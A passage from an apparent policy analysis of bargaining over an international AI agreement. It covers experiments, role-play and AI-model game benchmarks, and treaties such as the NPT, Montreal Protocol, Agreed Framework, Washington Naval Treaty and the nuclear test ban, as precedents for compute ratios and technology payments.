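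The students were also much less consistent than the theory predicted. With a long future, they accepted 39% of the generous offers in the second round, which cost them at least 57 cents on average. With a short future, they refused 35% of such offers, although refusing gained them at most 3 cents. Inexperience explained some of this, since refusals of generous offers in the long version rose from 43% to 61% with practice. Tingley also ran the game with a game theory class. Students who played after a lecture on repeated games were 9 percentage points more likely to refuse than those who played before it, but the margin of error ranged from −5 to 25 points.

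Experienced officials might therefore behave more as the theory predicts than the students did, which would hurt the chances of an agreement. Tingley saw no clear reason why people other than students would react to a longer future in the opposite way. But participants risked no more than a few dollars, and refusing an offer carried no risk of a real war.

B stands for whichever state expects to lose relative power, whether it is leading or trailing. In the experiment, power shifts by 40 percentage points whatever the players agree, and both know it. Real governments would have to guess the size of the shift, and they could also bargain over it. Tingley cites Chadefaux's 2009 result that the commitment problem can disappear if the players can negotiate over the distribution of power itself. States would be doing this if they agreed to fix the ratio of their compute, so Tingley's refusal rates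 are better evidence about a deal that doesn't cover compute than about one that fixes this ratio.

### Teams playing governments

Role-playing games include some of the politics that laboratory games leave out. In Intelligence Rising, participants play the leaders of states and AI companies as the technology advances. The organisers had run 43 games over four years when they published *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). International agreements emerged repeatedly in the games, as did challenges to their robustness. This fits the theory of commitment problems, but it is based on facilitators' observations across many different games and does not show how likely two governments would be to reach a deal.

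The choice of players matters more in simulated negotiations than in laboratory experiments, because the result depends on how well the players imitate someone else. Most came from the United States and Europe, and many were much more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. The organisers could not tell whether the confident players portrayed their roles more accurately. Even Americans had trouble switching quickly between playing a president of one party and a president of the other.

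An American playing China's leader might accept a fixed compute ratio because it seems reasonable to an American, and the game would then end in a deal that China's real leaders would refuse. Players who imagine a China more hostile than the real one could also reject a deal that its leaders would accept.

Players also came to know more about AI risk over the years, and games tended to focus on the harder parts of racing and coordination. If late games produced more or fewer agreements than early ones, the difference could therefore reflect the players and not the strategic situation. Role-play is more useful for finding offers and objections that nobody had thought of than for estimating whether a given offer would succeed.

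### AI models offered a payment

AI models can play thousands of games cheaply, so researchers can use them to compare many conditions. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 1,535 scenarios based on a catalogue of AI risks. In one scenario, a defence minister must choose between a verifiable limit on autonomous weapons and rapid deployment, while a rival makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the limit and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended accelerating.

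Each scenario follows one of six simple games with two players and two options. Each model played both sides, and Cobben and colleagues counted how often the two choices produced the highest combined payoff:

| Game | What makes it hard | Scenarios | Best joint outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each side gains by defecting, whatever the other does | 490 | 47% |
| Chicken | Each wants the other to back down, and disaster follows if neither does | 379 | 77% |
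| Stag hunt | Cooperation is best for both but risky alone | 317 | 57% |
| Coordination | The two must match without talking | 180 | 80% |
| Battle of the sexes | Both want to match, but on different options | 141 | 47% |
| No conflict | Nothing, since one option is best for both | 28 | 100% |

Cobben and colleagues then tested eight models on scenarios with an added passage offering some form of help. One version described side payments that depended on what each side did. The other four described messages, binding contracts, penalties or a trusted mediator. Without help, the models reached the best joint outcome 59% of the time. Contracts raised this rate by 13 percentage points, the smallest gain, and the mediator raised it by 18, the largest, with payments in between.

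That average covers games in which a payment would have different effects. In the prisoner's dilemma, a large enough transfer removes the reason to defect. In the battle of the sexes, which resembles the dispute over where to set a compute ratio, a transfer can compensate the side that gives way. Money should matter least in a pure coordination game, because the two sides already want the same thing and mostly need a way to choose the same option.

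The payments themselves may have had little effect. The nonbinding messages helped at least as much as binding contracts did, even though a selfish player in a prisoner's dilemma has no reason to act on such messages. The passages that Cobben and colleagues added to the prompts also name the actions that lead to a good joint outcome, so a model may have chosen an action because the prompt named it. A fairer test would name the same action in every prompt and vary only the size of the payment.

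Elsewhere in the study, Cobben and colleagues removed the story from the prisoner's dilemma and showed 14 of the models only a table of payoffs. The share of best joint outcomes fell from about 50% to about 3%, and Claude Opus 4.5 went from 98% to zero. The models' restraint in the weapons scenario therefore depended much more on how the stakes were described than on the structure of the game.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four bare games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. Without help, the models defected throughout. The researchers compared four remedies: repeating the game with the same partner, showing each player's reputation to new partners, letting a mediator choose on the players' behalf, and letting the players agree on payments that depended on their actions. Payments and mediation worked best.

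In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing, so defecting always earns a player 1 more than cooperating. If they first agree that a lone defector will pay the other 1.5, defecting against a cooperator brings only 1.5, less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector also brings 1.5, more than the 1 from defecting too, so a selfish player should cooperate whatever the other does.

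The models' explanations fit this account. In Cobben and colleagues' scenarios, joint outcomes were worse when models reasoned about their own payoffs. In Tewolde and colleagues' games, the models mostly justified their choices by self-interest, but with the remedies in place, cooperating was often in their interest. They also simulated a population in which the higher-scoring models became more common, and cooperation rose. A payment that works on selfish players is more relevant to rival governments than one that relies on goodwill.

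Repetition was much less effective when partners kept changing. This matters less for an agreement between the United States and China, because each would face the same partner every time.

These results are weak evidence of how governments would respond to a particular offer. All of Cobben and colleagues' games are symmetric, so neither side is ahead and neither has more to give up. The players hide nothing and cannot make counteroffers. The models were also trained on a great deal of game theory, and the best of them correctly identified the type of game about 97% of the time. Results also varied widely between models. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the best joint outcome in 98% of scenarios and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. All of these models are old by December 2026 standards, and providers had withdrawn two of them before the study was finished.

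The results are more directly relevant if governments ask AI models for advice, because Cobben and colleagues asked the models to recommend an action, not to take one. Two governments might well consult different models, and cautious advice to one government achieves little if the other gets advice to race. When Cobben and colleagues paired the answers of different models, the share of best joint outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma fell by 13 percentage points on average, and by 44 for Claude Opus 4.5.

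Both studies also leave out the hardest part of a side payment, which is collecting it. One of Tewolde and colleagues' games resembles a situation in which the leading state publishes its algorithms and hopes the trailing state will keep its side of the bargain. If the first player invests and the second shares the proceeds, each gets 10. If the second keeps everything, it gets 20 and the first gets nothing. A contract that charges the second player 11 for keeping everything would leave it with 9, so it would share. The experiment's rules guarantee that the second player pays the 11, but a state that had taken the algorithms and broken the agreement would have to be forced to pay.

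## History: treaties in which money or technology bought consent

When one government promises another money or technology in return for restraint, no experimenter makes sure that it pays. Governments have struck such bargains anyway, and these three are among the best documented:

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Montreal Protocol (1987, with a fund from 1990) | Agreed Framework (1994) |
|---|---|---|---|
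| Recipient | States without nuclear weapons | Developing countries | North Korea |
| Payment | Civilian nuclear technology and a pledge to negotiate disarmament | Money and technology for switching to other chemicals | Two power reactors, and fuel oil until the first was running |
| In return for | Not acquiring nuclear weapons, and accepting inspections | Phasing out chemicals that destroy ozone | Freezing and later dismantling a nuclear programme |
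| Timing | No schedule | Three-year budgets from 1991 | Oil from 1995, reactors by 2003 |
| Delivery | Much of the technology; disarmament in dispute | Yes | Most of the oil, neither reactor |

### Nuclear technology for states that gave up the bomb

By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the Non-Proliferation Treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons to states that lacked them, but they had offered those states nothing in return. Stafford and Trager, who treat the treaty as a precedent for their model of technology sharing, describe the objections that followed, some from the superpowers' allies. Several objectors had bargaining power because American intelligence had judged in 1958 that they could build nuclear weapons within a decade. The superpowers started revising the draft in the second half of 1967. After they added provisions for sharing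 civilian technology, the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968.

The final text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, sets out duties that vary a lot in precision. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 could keep their weapons. All other parties promised never to acquire any and to accept international inspections. In return, Article IV recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed all parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information. Article VI required all parties to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. Since the text sets no quantity of technology and no date for disarmament, it is hard to tell when a state has failed to meet its obligations under either article.

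Some scholars doubt that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was an exchange. Swango argued in 2014 that the United States did not consider itself committed to helping states that signed, and was willing to help some that did not. States have little reason to sign for a benefit they can get without signing. In 1974, India tested a nuclear explosive using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. *Supply to Deny* (Gibbons, 2019) argues that most major suppliers responded by helping only states that joined non-proliferation agreements, and that several governments, including those of Indonesia, Japan and Egypt, joined partly to get Western technology. The promise of technology probably helped to get the treaty adopted in 1968, but the technology did not become conditional on membership until after 1974.

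Published algorithms would raise the same difficulty. The leading state could withhold them until the trailing state signed, but once it published them, every other country could use them without accepting any restraint.

Paying with nuclear technology also risked helping recipients to break the deal, since power reactors produce plutonium, and plants that enrich uranium for fuel can enrich it further for bombs. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, found that civilian nuclear cooperation made the spread of weapons more likely, even when it consisted of training scientists. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that states with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely than other states to seek nuclear weapons, or to acquire them once they had a weapons programme. Miller's explanation is that an energy programme gives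 a state useful skills, but also draws the attention of foreign intelligence agencies and gives the state more to lose from sanctions.

These findings are compatible, because a state can receive nuclear help without building a power station, but neither is conclusive. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so Miller's tests could easily miss a real effect. A government that already wants a bomb has a reason to seek civilian help, which could exaggerate the effect Fuhrmann found. Stafford and Trager point out that in Fuhrmann's results, joining the treaty made a state less likely to start a weapons programme. If the offer of help persuaded a state to join, the harm from the technology has to be weighed against the benefit of membership.

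The disarmament pledge is the more disputed part of the payment. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but all five states that the treaty allowed to keep their weapons still have them. Arms control groups complain that disarmament has fallen short, as in the Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026).

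The other states could once press for concessions by threatening to let the treaty lapse when its original 25-year term ended. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely. As part of that bargain, the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2015, the United States blocked agreement at a review conference over a proposal for talks on creating such a zone. The other states no longer had an expiry date to use as leverage. They could still withdraw at three months' notice, but for most of them that would be a much more drastic step.

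The latest review conference, in May 2026, was the third in a row that failed to agree on a final document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that an important reason was a sentence ruling out nuclear weapons for Iran, which the United States insisted on keeping and Iran refused to accept. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that a single regional issue caused the deadlock each time. The failures are therefore weak evidence that states without nuclear weapons are abandoning the bargain because the nuclear powers haven't disarmed, and only North Korea has ever announced that it was leaving the treaty.

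### A fund for replacing ozone-destroying chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited their use. It gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but China and India stayed out. Both had large populations that would soon be buying refrigerators, and the added CFCs could have undone the cuts made elsewhere. It became clear that neither country would join without help.

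Both countries had not yet joined the protocol when they attended the London meeting of June 1990, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. The parties created a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' costs. They also made new arrangements for transferring technology and tightened the rules on trade with countries outside the protocol, according to ECOLEX's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*.

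The Multilateral Fund started with a budget of $160 million for 1991 to 1993, and the parties had agreed to add up to $80 million as more countries joined. China announced at a meeting in June 1991 that it would accede. The parties raised the fund to $200 million at the same meeting, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament. India joined a year later. Smaller countries responded too, and UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* records 17 accessions in the year after the London meeting. The fund's budget grew to $510 million for 1994 to 1996 and $540 million for 1997 to 1999.

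The fund covers only "incremental" costs, the extra cost of doing without the banned chemicals. If a refrigerator factory would cost $20 million with CFCs and $23 million with a substitute, the fund pays the $3 million difference. This brings the recipient roughly up to its reservation value and leaves most of the joint gain with the payers. A country also gains little by building CFC factories as a threat. A government can still overstate its costs, so a committee drawn equally from developed and developing countries reviews each project.

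The paying countries avoided most of the argument over how to divide the bill by adapting the scale that already set each country's United Nations dues. To limit the precedent, they stated in the amendment that the fund did not commit anyone to similar arrangements for other environmental problems. The developing countries won a safeguard, a clause recognising that their ability to comply would depend on receiving the money and technology.

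Trade restrictions make it harder to judge how much of this success was due to the money. Parties to the protocol could not import CFCs from countries outside it, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to those countries either. Suppose that giving up CFCs costs a country 2 units and that losing this trade costs it 1.5. Without the trade rules, other countries would have to pay it at least 2 to join. With them, a payment of 0.5 is enough. The country would then join even though this left it 1.5 worse off than before the treaty existed, apart from its share of the benefit of saving the ozone layer. The fund may have needed less money partly because countries that stayed out already stood to lose trade.

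The trade restrictions alone were evidently not enough for China and India. The original protocol's ban on imports from outsiders took effect in 1990, yet neither country joined until the fund existed. But the London meeting both tightened the trade rules and created the fund, so timing alone can't separate their effects. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, credits the fund and the guidelines for technology transfer with the protocol's success, but concludes that China and India also had other motives for ratifying.

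The payers also stood to gain far more than they spent. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion over the long run and bring it benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the benefits were only a tenth as large, they would far exceed the few hundred million dollars it took to bring in the two most populous countries.

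### Reactors and oil for North Korea

North Korea's nuclear programme caused a crisis in 1993, by which time the country had probably produced enough plutonium for at least one bomb. The United States chose to negotiate, and the two governments signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. According to the Congressional Research Service (2001), North Korea was to get two reactors with a combined capacity of 2,000 megawatts by 2003, along with 50,000 tons of heavy fuel oil in 1995 and 500,000 tons a year from 1996 until the first reactor was built.

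In return, North Korea would stop making plutonium at once and halt work on two larger reactors. It could wait at least five years before dismantling anything or letting inspectors into suspected nuclear waste sites. Both sides therefore put off the concessions that would be hardest to reverse.

The negotiators chose payments with limited military uses. Heavy fuel oil can run power stations but is of little use in tanks or aircraft. The promised light-water reactors were harder to use for weapons than North Korea's own, although they can also produce plutonium usable in a bomb. Some reports still alleged that North Korea had diverted part of the oil to uses the agreement did not allow.

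The United States arranged the deliveries through an international consortium, KEDO, and South Korea and Japan agreed to pay for most of the reactors. *A Bridge Too Far* (2006), a history of the consortium, describes a slow and uncertain start followed by impressive progress. The oil kept coming, but paying for it was a struggle. Its cost rose from about $30 million in 1995 to more than $100 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002), and Congress had to approve the American share each year. Republicans, many of whom disliked the deal, had won control of Congress less than three weeks after the signing. The agreement fixed the amount of oil, so the payers also bore the risk of rising prices.

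The reactors fell much further behind. The Congressional Research Service reported that, by September 2001, they were generally not expected to be finished until well after 2010. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* gives 2008 as the earliest likely date for the first reactor, five years behind schedule.

The agreement collapsed within about three months. In October 2002, American officials confronted North Korea over a secret programme to enrich uranium, which offered a different route to a bomb. KEDO suspended oil shipments in November. On 12 December, North Korea announced it would restart its frozen facilities, and by the end of the month the inspectors had left. On 10 January 2003, it declared it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day. It claimed to have served nearly all of the three months' notice in 1993, when it began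 to withdraw but suspended the decision.

Each side could accuse the other of breaking the agreement first. The reactors were already years late when the United States brought up North Korea's uranium programme, but North Korea had started the programme while it was still accepting oil. No one can know whether prompt delivery would have prevented this. A government that feared an American attack might have wanted a secret alternative even if the reactors had been built on time.

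The payment still bought the United States a delay, at a price that looks modest beside the cost of a war. The Carnegie Endowment (1998), an American think tank, judged that the framework had succeeded in its most important purpose, freezing North Korea's known nuclear programme. That freeze lasted about eight years, and North Korea did not test a bomb until 2006. But it kept its spent fuel rods, which still contained plutonium, and could restart its reactor within months.

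### Trade offers in alliance talks

Famous treaties are a poor guide to how often payment works, because talks that failed leave no treaty to study. Poast studied European alliance talks, including those that failed, and found that offering to add trade concessions raised the probability of agreement by about 36 percentage points.

That is a very large effect, and selection could account for some of it, since diplomats decide when to make such offers. Suppose that without offers, easy talks succeed 80% of the time and hard talks 20%. If diplomats offered trade only in the easy talks, offers would appear to raise the success rate by 60 points even if they had no effect. If diplomats instead offered trade only in the hard talks, and each offer added 36 points, those talks would succeed 56% of the time, which is still less than 80%, so offers would seem to make agreement less likely.

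Poast's comparison of similar cases corrects for factors that historians can observe, such as the states' military strength, but not for a private understanding between two foreign ministers. Talks that failed in secret may also be missing from the records.

*Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (Poast 2013) examines whether linked agreements also hold better. It covers buffer states, which lie between two rivals that are or have recently been at war. Their allies are often tempted to abandon them, so these alliances are a hard test. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer alliance violations and invasions than those with other alliances. Selection is a problem here too, because an ally that already has a strong interest in a buffer state may be more willing to trade with it.

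According to an ISSF review roundtable, Poast's later book on alliance talks gives more weight to whether the states' war plans are compatible, meaning that they agree on whom they would fight and how, and whether the states have attractive alternatives. Talks usually succeed when the plans match, as they did for NATO, and usually fail when the plans do not match and the states have good alternatives, as with Britain and Germany in 1901. Linkage may therefore work best for finishing a deal between states that already want roughly the same thing. For AI, the equivalent of compatible war plans would be agreement on which systems are dangerous, and side payments are unlikely to make up for a lack of agreement on that.

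### How far AI resembles these cases

None of these bargains involved a leader paying its closest military rival. In the 1968 nuclear treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union were on the same side, and China, which had tested a bomb in 1964, was among the states allowed to keep their weapons. The Montreal payments concerned refrigerators rather than weapons, and North Korea had no prospect of overtaking the United States. History therefore provides little evidence about whether fear that the other would gain more would stop the United States or China from paying its rival. The nuclear precedent fits better if the two countries together offer others AI technology in return for restraint, as some benefit-sharing proposals would have them do.

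Payment worked best when it replaced what the recipient was giving up. A country that stopped using CFCs could still have refrigerators. Nuclear electricity, however, did nothing for the security of a country that gave up nuclear weapons, and many of the states most able to build a bomb relied on an American or Soviet guarantee instead. Restraint on AI would involve both commercial and military losses. Access to powerful models for medicine or industry could make up for much of the commercial loss but not the military one, and rival powers are unlikely to accept each other's protection.

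Payment in algorithms would avoid the delays that weakened the Agreed Framework, because a laboratory can hand over a method in a day. Chip factories or lithography machines, like the reactors, would take years to deliver, depend on foreign suppliers, and have to survive changes of government. A trailing state that accepted immediate limits in return for a factory five years later would be in North Korea's position, and AI moves so fast that the factory might be obsolete by the time it opened.

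Reliable funding also needs an institution that can commit for longer than a year. The ozone fund's three-year budgets worked better than the annual votes in Congress that funded the oil shipments. But AI can change a lot in three years, so a fixed sum or a fixed list of methods could soon be worth far more or far less than the parties intended. A formula, such as publishing everything more than a year old, would adjust more easily.

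Export controls on chips could provide some of the pressure to join that trade restrictions provided for the ozone treaty, but only if countries that join get relief from the controls. Controls that stay in place whatever China does leave it equally worse off with or without an agreement, so they give it no reason to sign. The ozone restrictions also grew stronger with each country that joined, whereas chip controls depend on a handful of suppliers. An offer of technology can be less persuasive when a country can get it from other sellers. Egypt, which joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly for Western technology, now buys its reactors from Russia without accepting the strictest inspection rules available. If a country can download a capable model for free, offering it access to a slightly better one won't persuade it to accept much restraint.

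A deal that limits one route to a dangerous capability can leave another open. North Korea, for example, froze its plutonium programme and turned to uranium. A state that received algorithms in return for capping its large data centres could move its training runs to many small ones, or assign its best researchers to methods that need fewer chips. The published algorithms might help it do so, so the choice of algorithms matters as much to the bargain as their number.

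## History: talks that turned on a number or on the order of steps

Governments that share an aim can still fail to agree on a number or on who acts first. In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed on how many battleships each could keep. From 1958 to 1963 the nuclear powers failed to agree on how many inspections a nuclear test ban would need, and they settled for a narrower ban that needed none. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree whether nuclear disarmament should come before or after international controls, and they did not sign an agreement.

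### Sixty per cent of the American battle fleet

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, surprised the Washington Naval Conference on its opening day, 12 November 1921, by proposing that the main naval powers stop building battleships, scrap many of those they had, and hold the American, British and Japanese fleets at a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan wanted 70% of American strength rather than the 60% that this ratio allowed.

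Each side based its figure on a principle. Hughes wrote in a telegram that month (US State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*) that the only alternative to competition was "stopping where we are". By his count, Japan's existing strength was closer to 50% of America's than to 60%, so he considered 60% generous. He thought a ratio based on national needs would restart the race. Japan's 70% came from its war planners, who assumed that an attacking fleet had to be at least 50% stronger than the defending one (Oh, 2025, *Japan's Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936*). The American fleet would be only 43% stronger if Japan had 70% of its tonnage, but 67% stronger if Japan had 60%.

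The treaty, reprinted in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), allowed the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 60%. A ratio of 70% would have given Japan another 52,500 tons, a small difference equal to one and a half ships of the largest permitted size.

Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, who led the Japanese delegation, was less worried about the tonnage than about defending it in Tokyo. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, an American record of a 1936 meeting, reproduces minutes from 2 December 1921 in which Kato asked for help justifying the 60% ratio to his own people. He suggested that the United States stop adding to its bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii, and offered to leave several Japanese islands unfortified. Hughes would consider this only if Japan accepted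 the whole package, including the American ratio. The final treaty froze fortifications on most of the Pacific islands in question but exempted Hawaii. Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap, and the United States and Britain each got two more new ships to compensate.

The freeze could compensate Japan for the missing tonnage because, as the U.S. Naval Institute explains, an American fleet without forward bases would be weaker by the time it reached Japanese waters. If it lost a tenth of its strength in the crossing, its margin over a Japanese fleet at 60% would fall from 67% to 50%, the minimum that Japan's planners thought an attacker needed. The United States gave up much less by agreeing to the freeze than Japan gained. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, Hughes believed that Congress would never pay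 for major bases in Guam and the Philippines in peacetime.

Japan also had a poor alternative to a deal. Kato admitted that it could not keep up with further American building, and that the United States was the only country able to lend it money. The US Department of Defense's *United States Cryptologic History* concludes that Japan, the weakest of the three naval powers, would have fallen well below 60% if the race had continued.

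The Americans knew more about Japan's position than Kato realised. A codebreaking bureau under Herbert Yardley had read the telegrams in which Tokyo told its delegates the lowest ratio it would accept. In the theory of bargaining under private information, this should have been very valuable, because a negotiator who knows the other side's minimum can hold out for it without risking the deal. Accounts differ on how much it helped. The US Army describes the American position as powerful. The Defense Department's history is more sceptical, because Britain also insisted on 5:5:3, both countries had strong bargaining positions, and *The New York Times* had guessed Japan's minimum. The sceptical view is more convincing, since the Americans knew Japan's lowest ratio and still had to add the freeze on bases. They also had little success with Britain's codes, and both navies privately agreed that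 the treaty left Britain notably stronger at sea than the United States.

### Why Japan left

The 1922 treaty limited the total tonnage of capital ships and aircraft carriers, but not of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. Britain and Japan built many of these smaller ships, while the United States was unwilling to spend the money, and the real balance drifted almost to 5:4:3. At Geneva in 1927, the three countries tried and failed to extend the treaty's ratio to the smaller ships. Japan again wanted 70%. Britain offered the United States equality in every class, but at a tonnage that no American government would pay for. A ratio does not set absolute amounts, so a 9:1 compute ratio could mean nine million chips against one million or ninety million against ten million, and the second pair could be far more dangerous for everyone.

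In London in 1930, Senator David Reed and Ambassador Matsudaira Tsuneo reached a compromise with several percentages, so each government could quote the one that suited it. Japan would have 69.75% of American strength in smaller ships overall but only a little over 60% in heavy cruisers. The United States would finish its last heavy cruisers late, so Japan would have 72.2% of American heavy cruiser strength in 1935 and a declining percentage after that.

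Codebreaking may have made this agreement easier to reach. British codebreakers were reading every delegation's messages and learned that politicians in Tokyo would accept the best settlement available and make the admirals go along with it. This reassured the British that a deal was possible and made them more willing to compromise.

But the admirals could also work out the ratio, and Kato Kanji, the chief of the naval staff, demanded a clear 70% in cruisers. The prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, overruled him with the emperor's help, and a gunman shot Hamaguchi soon after he had secured ratification. By 1934 the navy's hardliners had forced out the moderates. That December, Japan gave notice that it would leave the 1922 treaty. In a statement reported in Papers Past's *Full Security*, its government said that the ratios no longer made Japan secure and called for a "common upper limit",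 which meant parity. In *Statement of the Secretary of State*, Hull (1934) replied that countries with different defensive needs could be equally secure without equal fleets. Japan's delegates walked out of the next conference in January 1936.

Japan's overall share in smaller ships had risen to almost 70% by then, so the size of the ratio does not explain its departure very well. Matsudaira blamed the American law of 1924 that barred Japanese immigrants, which he said made the lower ratio look like another mark of racial inferiority. President Roosevelt thought this was a smokescreen. Oh notes that Japan stayed in the system for years after the law passed, and argues that its leaders accepted a smaller navy in return for standing among the great powers until the Depression discredited them. Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from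 the Washington System*, argues that leaving was rational for the navy as an institution, and blames a political system that let the navy impose its choice on the government. The two explanations are compatible, because the ratio survived as long as the leaders who had accepted it in return for status could control the naval officers who cared only about the number of ships. Asada (1993), in *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, shows that opposition within the navy grew throughout the calm of the 1920s.

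The freeze on Pacific bases ended with the naval ratio. Britain proposed renewing the freeze separately in 1936, but the American officials in Pell's record refused. They saw it as part of a linked bargain that Japan had already broken, and would not continue it without a concession in return. An AI leader that had published its algorithms as a concession could not take them back in the same way.

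### Counting ships and counting chips

Hughes's principle of stopping at existing strength would appeal to the leading country in an AI negotiation, but it would leave China much further behind than it left Japan. If the United States has 7 to 9 times as much compute as China, China's share is 11% to 14% of the American total, less than a quarter of the 60% limit that Japan came to resent. The existing ratio is also harder to establish for chips than for ships. The naval treaty lists by name and tonnage all 70 capital ships that its five signatories, including France and Italy, could keep, while China alone had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, perhaps a third of them smuggled.

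Disposal of surplus AI chips would also be harder to check than disposal of surplus warships. The naval treaty gave its signatories six months to remove the guns, ammunition and other fighting equipment from each surplus ship, and another year to sink it, break it up or turn it into a target. Everyone knew which ships existed, so they could tell if one had not been disposed of. With chips, an inspector could watch a state crush a million of them without knowing how many it had left.

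It is also unclear what compute ratio would make either side secure. Japan's planners had their 50% rule, which might have been wrong but let negotiators convert bases into tonnage. Nobody has a comparable rule for AI. A ninth of the leader's compute might be enough to deter an attack, or might be useless if the leader reaches some decisive capability first.

The most serious problem with the comparison is that the value of a chip can change much faster than the value of a ton of battleship. Navies modernised old battleships and learned to use aircraft during the 1920s, but the value of a ton changed slowly enough for the ratio to last 14 years. Better algorithms can change the value of a chip within months. If both states have algorithms that double what each chip can do every year, their ratio stays the same, but after three years a cap of a million chips permits eight times as much capability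 as the negotiators intended. To hold capability constant, both states would have to give up half of their chips every year.

If instead the leader invents all the new methods and the trailing state gets each of them a year late, the leader's effective advantage is twice the ratio of chips. Publishing the methods immediately would therefore compensate the trailing state and also keep the agreed ratio close to the real one, which naval negotiators hardly had to think about.

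Negotiators could trade the publication delay against the number of chips. With the same yearly doubling, a chip ratio of 4.5 with a one-year delay gives the leader the same effective advantage as a ratio of 9 with immediate publication. A leader that cares most about secrecy might prefer the delay, and one that cares most about chips might prefer the higher ratio. The equivalence assumes that the trailing state invents nothing itself and that the methods work as well on a small stock of chips as on a large one. Neither assumption is quite true of China, so the parties would also have to negotiate the exchange rate between delay and chips.

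### Seven inspections or three

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), all three stopped testing while they talked, and the pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Early on, Soviet and Western scientists jointly endorsed a system for monitoring a ban, according to a history published by the Hoover Institution. But instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to inspect some suspicious sites each year.

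According to a chronology in Time, the United States suggested 20 inspections a year in August 1960, and the Soviet Union suggested three. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven, and the Soviet Union was again willing to consider two or three.

Suppose that instruments record 50 suspicious events a year, that three of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random. Three visits would have a 17% chance of finding at least one of the tests, seven visits would have a 37% chance, and five visits, the obvious compromise between three and seven, would have a 28% chance. Inspectors who picked the most suspicious sites would do better. Seven visits would be more effective than five, but it is hard to believe that either country's security depended on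 the difference.

The number of inspections needed also depended on the quality of the detection instruments. If better instruments cut the number of suspicious events from 50 to 10, three random visits would have a 30% chance of finding a single test, compared with 14% for seven visits among 50 events. The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, recognized this in March 1963. It argued that the United States had tacitly admitted that a treaty needed very few inspections by asking for only seven, and that the Soviet Union had tacitly admitted that three would do it no harm.

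Neither government seems to have based its number of inspections on what it needed. The US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that Kennedy administration officials disagreed about how many inspections were necessary. In the US State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, an American negotiator reported that the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov denied that the number had any scientific basis and considered national instruments entirely sufficient. The two men also disagreed about monitoring stations on Soviet soil. The American wanted international staff at every station, whereas Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would allow only two or three automatic stations. A compromise of five inspections would not have settled this dispute.

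Some evidence suggests that the number of inspections was a real obstacle. By 1963 the American and Soviet governments had both accepted inspection in principle and had narrowed the gap between their numbers from 17 to about four. In July 1963 Khrushchev signalled that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests and so needed no inspections. The West had long preferred this to a full ban that it could not verify. ADST (2016), an archive of interviews with American diplomats, records that the American, British and Soviet governments signed the treaty 21 days after their negotiators met in Moscow. This speed shows that inspection was the main obstacle, but not that the number was. The dispute over the number reflected Soviet fears of spying and Western fears of cheating. The West also worried that weak verification would set a precedent for later agreements, which can make a small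 concession look large.

The treaty ended American, British and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, which had spread radioactive fallout. But because the parties had avoided the question, the United States and the Soviet Union could go on testing underground, and they did so for more than 25 years.

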